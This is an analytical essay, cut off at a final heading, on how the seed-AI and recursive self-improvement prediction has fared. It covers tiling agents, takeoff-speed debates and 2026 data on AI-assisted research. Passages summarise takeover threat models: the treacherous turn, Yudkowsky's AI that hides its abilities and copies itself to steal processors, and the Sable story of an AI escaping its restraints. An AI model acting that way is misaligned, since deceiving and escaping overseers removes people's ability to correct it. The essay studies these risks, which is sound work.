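| Who | Period discussed | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | the 2008 debate | Was self-improvement a good guide to what would happen? | No, it left out the progress that came first |
| Yudkowsky in 2021 | his earlier writing in general | What did he claim it would do? | Take AI far beyond the human level |
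| Soares | mainly around 2008 | Why did MIRI write so much about it? | To answer people who doubted that AI could far exceed humans |
| Christiano | 2022 and after | Does MIRI's present view depend on it? | Apparently, since MIRI dismisses ordinary alignment work |
| The reviewer | about 2006 to 2011 | What did the institute expect and intend? | To build a seed AI |

Several of these answers are compatible. The institute could have planned to build a seed AI in 2006, used self-improvement to argue with doubters in 2008, and stopped depending on it by 2022. Soares and the reviewer even agree that Yudkowsky once thought seed AI was the most likely route.

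They still disagree about motive. The reviewer is clearly right about *The Plan to Singularity* and the recruiting text, because Yudkowsky was addressing people who might help him build the machine. Soares has a better case for the debate with Hanson, since Yudkowsky later said that he had let the audience influence what he argued there. But Yudkowsky believed in the fast, local takeoff he was defending, so in persuading his readers he was largely telling them what he expected.

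## What later research and risk arguments took from self-improvement

Suppose an AI could never improve its own design or help to build a better one. Some of the early warnings about AI would lose their basis, and others would hardly change:

| Claim | If AI never improves itself |
|---|---|
| An AI's goals must stay the same while it rewrites itself | The original problem disappears, but a related one about trust remains |
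| One project may gain a decisive lead | Still possible, if AI progresses very fast for some other reason |
| The first powerful AI has to be right first time | Depends on how much people can learn from weaker AI |
| AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend | Unaffected, though a weaker AI could do less harm |

### Goals that survive a rewrite

The claim about stable goals depended most on self-improvement, and it led to some of MIRI's most distinctive research. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that an AI's goals would survive a billion modifications in a row, which ordinary testing can't give. If each modification had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goals, the goals would survive all billion only about 37 per cent of the time. A mathematical proof does not become less reliable with repetition, so it was natural to study an AI that would modify itself only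 after proving that the new version was safe.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, announced a draft on research he had done with Marcello Herreshoff. A "tiling" agent is willing to build agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Christiano, who later became one of the main critics of the idea of a sudden takeoff, helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012.

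Imagine a parent agent that acts only when it has proved, in some system of logic, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a cleverer child that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. The parent can't work out each of the child's future actions, because then the child would not be cleverer. It has to reason about all of them at once:

1. The child will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
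2. Whatever the logic proves is true.
3. So every action the child takes will be safe.

The parent can't justify the second step because it uses the same logic as the child, so it would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent logic strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. Such a logic can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" only when it can already prove X.

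To see why, take any claim X, however absurd, and suppose the logic does accept that if X has a proof, X is true. Now construct a sentence L that says "if L has a proof, then X is true". Logicians have a standard way of building sentences that refer to themselves like this. The trouble then comes in four steps:

1. Suppose L has a proof. The logic can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Together with what L says, this gives a proof of X.
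2. So if L has a proof, X has a proof too.
3. We assumed that if X has a proof, X is true. So if L has a proof, X is true.
4. But this is exactly what L says, so we have just proved L. Since L has a proof, X is true.

X could be "two plus two is five" or "this action is safe". A logic that included the assumption that everything it proves is true could therefore prove anything, and an agent that relied on it could approve any action.

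The parent could avoid the problem by giving the child a weaker logic, since a stronger logic can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation would then need a weaker logic than the last, so a parent that starts ten levels up runs out of levels after ten generations. Starting infinitely high doesn't help, because any sequence of steps down ends after a finite number of them. The descendants also lose mathematical ability, whereas a self-improving AI is supposed to become more capable.

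Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical ways around this. In one, the logic includes an unknown number *k*, which works like a supply of trust. If the child proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for *k* − 1. The agents don't know what *k* is, but a mathematician outside the system can show that it may be as large as anyone likes. Parent and child can then use the same logic. However, it isn't clear what *k* would mean for a real machine. Another solution also avoids the loss of strength, but it leaves the agent believing that a stronger theory, such as standard set theory, contains a contradiction, and nobody would want to build an AI to either design.

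### Trusting a cleverer mind

MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Soares on a more general version of the problem. They used the term "Vingean reflection", after Vernor Vinge, for an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The agent has to reason abstractly, because if it could predict in detail what those versions would do, it would already be as intelligent as they are.

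People already reason like this about machines. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee exactly how a game would go, but they knew how it searched through possible moves, which gave them good reason to believe that its moves would be aimed at winning and would be effective.

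The original tiling problem arises only if an AI modifies itself or builds another. Deep learning also makes the proposed solution much less practical, because a proof that a change to a network's billions of parameters preserves some goal might be about as complicated as the parameters themselves.

MIRI has since defended this research as a way to understand reasoning in general. In 2021 Bensinger described the aim as understanding intelligence and optimisation more deeply by studying cases where the usual mathematical models of agents break down. Those models often assume that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, or that it affects the world only through simple, well-defined channels. Both assumptions fail for an agent that is part of the world and has to reason about its own workings. On this account, the researchers were trying to become less confused about agents,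 and their work did not assume that a real AI would run on formal proofs.

The 2015 abstract partly supports him. Fallenstein and Soares already thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They used proofs because these were the best available model of abstract reasoning, and hoped the work would lead to insights for more realistic approaches. So MIRI did not invent the broader purpose, a general understanding of reasoning, after deep learning succeeded. But the researchers thought they needed that understanding because of self-improvement. The abstract says that agents able to improve themselves might far surpass human intelligence, which made it vital that the result of an "intelligence explosion" be aligned with human interests.

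The research has continued with agents that choose whatever has the best expected result, without having to prove anything. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that their properties would last. The underlying question of when one agent can justifiably trust another also applies to an AI that hands work to a different AI, and to people deciding whether to rely on either.

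### How far ahead a leader gets

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave the fullest argument for a decisive lead. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In his account, whether the first project gets one depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between that project and its nearest rival.

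In past technology races, the leader has often been months or a few years ahead of the nearest rival. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. If a takeoff lasts a few days and the nearest rival is four months behind, the leader will have finished before the rival starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the takeoff lasted months or years.

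A small calculation shows how much the speed matters. Suppose the nearest rival always stays six months behind and the ability of AI, on some agreed scale, keeps doubling at a fixed rate:

| Time for ability to double | Leader's ability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | about 67 million times |

The result is the same whatever makes ability double so quickly, so a decisive lead does not strictly require self-improvement. But self-improvement was a large part of Bostrom's reason for expecting such speeds, because it lets the AI do most of the work of improving itself. If humans still do most of the research, a doubling every week or month is much harder to explain. The calculation also assumes that the rival never catches up by copying, and this assumption is less likely to hold the longer the takeoff lasts.

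A country or project with a lead over its rivals may not use it to take control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. Bostrom argued that an AI might lack some of the constraints on governments, such as an aversion to risking what they already have and the difficulty of getting many people to act together.

In his main example of a takeover, an AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, plans in secret, and then acts openly. Another idea in the book, the "treacherous turn", depends less on self-improvement. An AI with unwanted goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once they can no longer stop it, it pursues those goals. An AI might become that powerful by redesigning itself, but its makers could also bring this about by training a larger version or putting it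 in charge of more things.

### Danger at a slower pace

In "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), Christiano proposed a way to measure the disagreement. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with around 3 per cent recently. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be faster than any past growth in the world economy.

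Yudkowsky's best evidence for a sudden jump was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so it could easily have missed small changes that would have made them much better at both. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected them to find such changes early and benefit from them gradually.

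The following year, in "What Failure Looks Like", Christiano described two ways people might lose control without a sudden jump. Neither requires an AI to redesign itself. It is easier to train AI to improve something people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, than something they actually care about, such as being safe. As AI takes over more decisions, the measurements might keep improving while people gradually lose the ability to understand or change what is going on. Training might also produce systems that want influence and behave well because good behaviour is how they get it.

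Tom Adamczewski described this change in "A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk" (2019). He found three main features in Bostrom's argument: the danger comes from AI with the wrong goals, its abilities jump suddenly, and a catastrophe is likely as a result. Christiano and Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, kept the concern about goals but dropped the jump. Others worried about dangers that don't depend on an AI's goals, such as criminals misusing it or great powers going to war over it. Adamczewski thought it would help if people who prioritized AI said which of these arguments had persuaded them. This was reasonable to ask, because someone who keeps a conclusion after replacing the argument for it may have found a better argument or may simply be attached to the conclusion.

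Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments in a 2018 talk and in a 2020 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He thought they relied heavily on a jump from fairly limited systems to one extremely powerful AI. If abilities increase gradually, people will probably see problems in weaker systems first and have a chance to fix them.

Garfinkel also questioned the claim about unintended goals, which doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff. Bostrom had argued that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and that a wide range of goals would give it a reason to seek power. Garfinkel replied that we can infer little from this about which AI people will build, because engineers don't choose at random from all possible designs. For example, if an aircraft had 100 windows that could each be open or shut, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements would have them all shut, but passengers wouldn't need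 to worry that the crew would take off with a window open.

Garfinkel thought that making an AI capable and giving it suitable goals were usually part of the same job. For example, a cleaning robot that rips open cushions to get at the dust is not a good cleaning robot, so its makers would have to fix this before they could sell it.

This is a good reply when bad goals produce visibly bad behaviour. It is weaker against the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well because people are watching, and so looks like a finished product. An AI can do this without improving itself, as long as it recognises that some situations give it more freedom than others, which might happen even if its abilities have grown slowly.

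In "AGI Safety from First Principles" (2020), Ngo tried to restate the case for concern with fewer hidden assumptions. He called the basic version the "second species argument":

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. As a result, they will gain control of humanity's future.

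None of these premises mentions self-improvement. Ngo discussed it under the first premise, as one of three ways AI could move beyond the human level. The others were that people could make many copies of an AI and that the copies could learn from each other. He considered the speed of progress under the fourth premise, because it affects whether people could respond in time. But he treated it as only one factor, along with how well people understand their AI systems and whether they can cooperate.

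Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to find out how far opinion had diverged, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. One was Bostrom's, in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. Two came from Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like", and the others included war and deliberate misuse.

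Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published the results in 2021. Their main finding was that the researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and that most were very uncertain about their own estimates. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers don't show how likely the researchers thought one was, and the 60 people who did not reply may have had different views. But if the field had still relied mainly on a sudden intelligence explosion, its members should have agreed much more on Bostrom's scenario.

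### Yudkowsky against Christiano

Yudkowsky did not accept the gradual picture. On 14 September 2021, he wrote a running commentary on "Takeoff Speeds" and then discussed it with Christiano. They disagreed even about whether economic growth is a useful measure (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". If he is right, the economy won't double in four years first, so watching growth will give no warning.

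As in his conversation with Ngo, he expected regulation to hold weaker AI back. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time on bureaucracy, so an AI that could do it in an hour would make little difference.

Mostly, though, he attacked the idea that an AI slightly worse than the first very powerful one must have an effect only slightly smaller. He gave three reasons:

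- An AI built with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not be 95 per cent as capable. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, was mostly made of known techniques, yet it was far better at the game than earlier programs.
- A small difference in ability can lead to a big difference in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait, whereas one that can hide everything has reason to act.
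- An AI might improve itself. Yudkowsky imagined one that has been helping with experiments inside DeepMind. Its makers use it to improve itself and give it ten times the computing time. It becomes much more general, realises that it should hide its abilities, and builds a secret copy elsewhere on the internet, which steals processors until it reaches superintelligence.

He immediately warned readers not to treat the third story as the "lynchpin" of his worldview. He was only showing that there were "non-ruled-out models" in which a gradual build-up led to a sudden result. He was explicitly using self-improvement as an illustration here, though the passage shows only how he was using it in 2021.

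The first two reasons hold without self-improvement, so Yudkowsky could drop it and still expect a sudden takeoff. He also rejected Christiano's answer about chimpanzees. He granted that AI developers were aiming for something different from what evolution had selected for, but thought the human case still showed that a small change in design could make a mind much more general. Developers might come across such a change before weaker systems had transformed the economy.

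Yudkowsky is right that a gradual process can have sudden effects, and one example is enough to show it. But Christiano was making a claim about what usually happens, and a list of possible exceptions doesn't show how probable they are. Christiano also objected that Go was not a competitive industry. When many companies are already spending heavily to improve a product, there should be fewer large improvements left for one of them to find. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the networks behind systems like GPT-3 were developing somewhat more as Christiano described, because they learned shallow patterns across a very wide range of subjects.

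Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding predictions on which they clearly differed. One was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky above 16 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. On this result alone, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should have moved to favouring Yudkowsky's by at least two to one. The result is modest evidence that progress can be faster than Christiano expected, but it does not directly bear on whether an AI will redesign itself.

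### One chance to get it right

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that building a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods will cause human extinction. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that its maker, a company called Galvanic, leaves to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out how to get around its restraints, escapes, and eventually takes over the world.

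In *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier (2025) complained that the book left out a premise it needed. Collier is worried about superintelligent AI herself, but she wrote that a fast takeoff was central to the book's case and got only two sentences, in the introduction. She focused on the claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." In her view, this assumes that current AI is too different from a superintelligence for people to learn much from studying it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people should get more than one attempt.

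Collier reports that Yudkowsky, who had seen an earlier version of the review, replied that he didn't think his arguments depended on a fast takeoff. Max Harms, who works at MIRI but did not write the book, defended this position at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, and says Yudkowsky does too. But he says Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the Sable story without one, to show that the danger doesn't depend on it. Sable can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only well after humans have lost power. The argument also doesn't require one AI to get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for the right moment to act.

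To explain why there would be only one chance, Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid discovered late. Everything people already know about spacecraft is relevant to deflecting it, but they have time for only one attempt. Similarly, Harms argued, experiments on weaker AI might teach researchers a lot, but the first misaligned AI able to take over the world will do so.

In reply, Collier withdrew her strongest wording and accepted that the book's argument does not require a classic intelligence explosion. She still thought it required a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the dangerous AI and earlier ones. Her main evidence was the Sable story, in which an AI seems to acquire new abilities and a new desire to escape in a single night. Another commenter answered that Sable had the same kinds of thoughts as earlier systems but was clever enough to act on them. The commenter added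 that Sable's makers had combined three technical advances, each of which seemed plausible.

The two sides mean different things by "right first time". In *Creating Friendly AI*, the first version had to be free of irrecoverable errors because it might improve itself beyond human control before anyone could correct it. In the 2025 argument, people have to get the first AI that could defeat humanity right, even if they have already built and studied many weaker ones. This version of the claim doesn't depend on self-improvement, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone, but it also no longer implies that people will be unprepared.

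Collier disputes that further step. She can accept that there is some chance of failure, and says she would agree that it is unacceptably high. But the book's title says that everyone dies. To be certain of that, Yudkowsky and Soares need a strong reason to think that lessons from weaker systems won't be enough. A sudden explosion would be one, since it would leave little time to learn. Harms offers a different reason, that the problem is too hard for our civilisation to solve even with a decade of gradual progress, but that claim needs its own evidence.

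Collier and Harms also disagree about what Yudkowsky used to think. According to Collier, in 2006 he expected an AI's values to change drastically as it improved itself. The new book instead says that AI will have strange values because companies train it rather than design it by hand. She finds it suspicious that such different premises lead to the same conclusion. Harms doesn't remember the argument about self-improvement ever being made in that form. He says the problem was always that nobody knew how to give an AI the right values to begin with.

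The older texts give some support to two worries, that an AI will start with the wrong goals and that its values will change. Yudkowsky's warning about an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces is an example of the first. But his demand for values that survive a billion modifications, and the years MIRI spent on tiling agents, show that he also took the second seriously. Only the worry about change depended on self-improvement, while the worry about wrong goals applies at least as well to trained networks, whose makers can't write the goals in directly.

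The philosopher William MacAskill was also disappointed by the book. In the comments under Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill* (2025), he objected mainly to its certainty and to its claim that only a worldwide halt would make a real difference. Defenders of the book had said that current safety research was relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it was insufficient, particularly if future researchers have help from AI about as capable as they are. He preferred many partial measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

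MacAskill does expect AI to speed up AI research. His best guess was that once AI has fully automated the work, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years at the current rate. He put the probability of a much larger intelligence explosion at 10 to 20 per cent. He thought this might explain much of why he was more optimistic than people such as Carl Shulman, who otherwise shared most of his outlook. People can now argue that AI is dangerous without mentioning self-improvement, but how much of it they expect still affects how likely they think a catastrophe is.

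## How the seed AI prediction compares with what happened

No seed AI exists, and no AI has gone from human level to far beyond it within weeks. But the early prediction had several parts, and events have tested some more than others, so the outcome so far doesn't by itself show how good the prediction was. Yudkowsky and his institute had expectations about who would build the AI, what it would improve, how capable it would be when it started, and whether it would improve itself before gaining other great powers. They also expected the rise to be fast and to put one project far ahead of the rest.

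### AlphaGo Zero

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules and using no human games. A neural network suggested moves, and a search explored where they led. The search produced better moves than the network alone, so training adjusted the network towards those moves, and the improved network then guided the next search. After three days the program was superhuman, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to that point.

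In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, an essay MIRI published on 20 October 2017, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. Hanson had emphasised accumulated knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries and played better without it. Hanson had also expected AI makers to need components from many specialised companies, but a single laboratory built AlphaGo Zero with a simple design. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human.

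Yudkowsky wrote that most of his argument for FOOM had been about self-improvement, but he now saw from Go that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, and concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's views than his own position was.

That spectrum combines several questions. AlphaGo Zero passed the best humans more quickly, and with a simpler program, than Yudkowsky had expected, but the result counted against his view of the importance of self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero did have a feedback loop, since better play produced better training games. Its method of learning stayed the same throughout, however, so by Yampolskiy's standard it improved at Go without becoming better at improving. It is therefore evidence that AI can pass humans suddenly and that self-improvement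 need not be the cause.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system. A program can learn it by self-play because the rules are complete, a computer can play a huge number of games, and every game has a clear winner. Nobody can practise running a company or developing a drug in this way. But he argued that people had taken centuries to learn Go even though they had all the information they needed. He invited anyone who thought the real world was much harder to learn than Go to write down that assumption and watch for evidence against it.

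Hanson was not persuaded. Programmers had long had simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and he regarded AlphaGo Zero as another. Most software solves problems by combining many tools in complicated ways, so he thought one more tool was little evidence that a small team could outdo the rest of the world at everything. One reader who found Hanson's view more convincing said long-run data could change their mind if it showed AI becoming more capable without becoming more complicated.

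According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), all current frontier models use the same basic architecture, the Transformer, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This favours Yudkowsky's view that simple designs can go a long way. But these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without, so Hanson's emphasis on content looks better supported for them than it did for Go.

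Christiano's objection that Go was not a competitive industry applies here too. But another participant in the takeoff debate pointed out that how crowded an industry is depends on how it is defined. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were seriously working on heavier-than-air flight, although plenty were working on balloons and airships. Similarly, a small group that finds a new kind of AI may be the only one working on it for a while, even if many companies are making the ordinary kind. Competition therefore makes a jump like AlphaGo's less likely but doesn't rule it out.

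### What Claude does for its makers

The best evidence about self-improvement now comes from AI companies, which use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures. It reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

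In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Another of Anthropic's tests resembles the self-optimising compiler. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These gains depend on how much the original program can be improved, so companies can't expect to train real models 52 times as fast. But the comparison shows that later models are much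 better at one part of AI research.

A compiler that optimises itself gets no better at finding further optimisations, but each new Claude model has been better at this than the last. It is unclear how much of the improvement from one model to the next came from Claude's own work. If most of it came from human ideas and more computing power, the self-improvement loop is still weak.

Claude can also carry out a whole research project when people choose the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work,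 using about $18,000 of computing. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had also written the scoring rules.

Choosing what to work on is harder for Claude. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. The judge, a separate copy of Claude that could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51 per cent. But when Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic says Claude's judgement about goals still has large gaps.

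In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates each kind of research work from 0, where AI is not involved, to 5, where it works with no human in the loop. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

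Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists two problems that the company acknowledged: there is no standard way to make such measurements, and it is risky to have AI systems evaluate work that AI produced. The word "leads" can also mislead, because a person still chooses Claude's tasks.

### How much faster the research has become

Making one part of research much faster may speed up the whole only slightly. Suppose a project takes 100 days and half of that is writing code. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes about 6 days instead of 50, and the project takes 56. That makes the project about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

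The most recent outside estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. On 5 November 2026, AP (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it.

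A company can also speed up by hiring people and buying computers, so the doubling doesn't show how much Claude contributed. A more informative measure would be how much slower the research would go without Claude. Yudkowsky applied this test to the chip industry, and guessed that having to use old computers would have lengthened Intel's doubling time by only about 6 per cent. If Anthropic's researchers are even one and a half times as productive with Claude as without it, far less than they estimated in the poll, the loop in AI research is already much stronger than the one he described at Intel.

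A strong feedback loop does not necessarily lead to runaway growth. In 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that he expected a time when AI made the whole field progress twice as fast, after accounting for the usual bottlenecks. He suggested that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year. METR's figure is for one company, and a single doubling can't show whether the next will come sooner. The figure is compatible with runaway growth, a steady boost, or a gain that soon fades.

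But research could become dangerously fast before AI does all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, criticised the company's argument because it overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. A company that waits for AI to become fully autonomous before taking precautions may act too late.

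### The prediction, part by part

The table compares the seed AI picture of 2001 to 2011 with the situation in late 2026.

| Part of the prediction | What the early writers expected | Late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | A small team with a few deep insights | Large companies with enormous computing power | Wrong |
| What the AI improves | Its own code, which its makers understand | The software and experiments used to train new networks | Mostly wrong |
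| Where it starts | Well below human level | After models could already do many skilled tasks | Mostly wrong |
| What comes first | Self-improvement, then other great powers | Other powerful abilities | Wrong |
| Speed | Weeks or less, or at most about two years | No takeoff yet, but faster progress | Undecided |
| Locality | One project far ahead | Several companies near the front | Undecided, but against it so far |

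The idea that a few people in a basement would build the seed AI is the clearest failure. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In 2013 Yudkowsky listed, among other possibilities, that someone with money might succeed by putting vast computing power behind methods that scale, but this was not the picture he usually gave.

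A related prediction has done better. In 2008 he thought the first AI to FOOM would almost certainly come from people who were trying to cause it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic is one of several companies focusing on recursive self-improvement. If one of them succeeds, he will have been right that people would cause it deliberately, even though none of these companies began with a seed AI.

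Yudkowsky was also right that AI could become very useful to its makers as a programmer. SWE-bench, a standard test, measures whether models can fix software given real bug reports. Anthropic reports that models went from solving a few per cent of the problems to nearly all of them in two years. But this ability came from training on examples and practice, and nobody had to design a "codic cortex". The code Claude writes is mostly the software around a network. A new model still gets its abilities from training, so Claude doesn't redesign its mind by editing a program that it and its makers understand.

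It also started late. Until 2023, people at Anthropic wrote code much as programmers did elsewhere, and early chatbots then helped them with short pieces. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours, 180 times as long. Claude took over most of the coding only towards the end of that period. It is still worse than good researchers at choosing problems, so AI began helping with AI research before it matched humans at everything, but a seed AI was meant to start with far less ability.

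Of the seed AI prediction's mistakes, the one about what would come first matters most for the later argument about risk. In the first weeks of Anthropic's security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, although it couldn't design its own successor. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI seizing poorly defended computers as part of its takeoff. Mythos Preview had some of the skills this would need without a takeoff. So people have time to study powerful AI that hasn't gone through an intelligence explosion, as Ngo and Christiano had expected.

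Speed is harder to judge, because Yudkowsky's forecast was about what happens once an AI can improve itself strongly and keep doing so, and no AI has reached that point. He also allowed for a takeoff of two years, so a defender could say that one began in 2025. The rise in the share of work Claude leads, from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, is not strong evidence of this, because a share can't exceed 100 per cent and doesn't measure how fast the results improve.

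Events have so far followed the path Christiano described in 2021. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large increase in coding speed well before anything decisive. Yudkowsky did not clearly predict otherwise, and agreed that OpenAI's early coding model Codex would improve and attract imitators. This part of the record therefore supports Christiano more than it counts against Yudkowsky.

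On locality, Hanson expected that no team would be very far ahead of the others if AI developed like most software, and that is roughly how things stand. Anthropic says that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop together, which would hardly be necessary if one of them were already far ahead of the rest.

A leader could still pull away if AI begins to make large discoveries inside companies that don't publish them. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that projects that kept their methods secret would be more like competing species than like countries that learn from each other. Anthropic said it had cut evidence from METR's report to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

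### What the term covers now

People often say in 2026 that recursive self-improvement has begun, but whether this is true depends on the definition. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet". Ghaffary similarly defines it as an AI being able to improve itself with little or no human help.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term recursive self-improvement "very inclusively". The term covers cases where humans still do almost all the work, where the AI helps build an entirely new system instead of changing itself, and where the gains quickly fade. This breadth is reasonable because an equation that describes the feedback loop can apply to all of these cases. But by this definition, recursive self-improvement was happening at least as early as 2016, when researchers used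 AI to find better ways of training neural networks.

Academics have also adopted the term. Researchers planned a workshop on recursive self-improvement for April 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and expected more than 500 people. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, thought the subject was at an early stage and wanted to encourage many methods of improving an AI's skills. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, was appalled that researchers were treating it as an ordinary technical problem. Some of this disagreement may come from the name, because many methods of improving an AI's skills are very different from the process that early writers feared.

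Recursive self-improvement is happening in the broad sense, which includes loops that fizzle out, but this doesn't confirm the forecast of 2001. Yudkowsky predicted that a single seed AI would improve extremely fast, with little human help. Claude's work is still some evidence for the forecast, because it shows that AI can contribute a great deal to AI research, which any takeoff of this kind requires.

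A slow self-improvement loop also doesn't refute the weak conclusion that AI will eventually far exceed humans, because that conclusion sets no deadline and doesn't depend on a loop. Evidence of a ceiling on AI capability close to the human level would be a much better objection.

Anthropic considers a future in which progress stalls. For example, more data and computing might not produce good research judgement, and going further might need an idea as important as the Transformer. The company thinks this is unlikely and expects AI to automate much of the work while people keep setting the direction, at least for a time. A stall would count against the strong conclusion, especially if it lasted, but someone might still find the missing idea later.

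### Who claims to have been right

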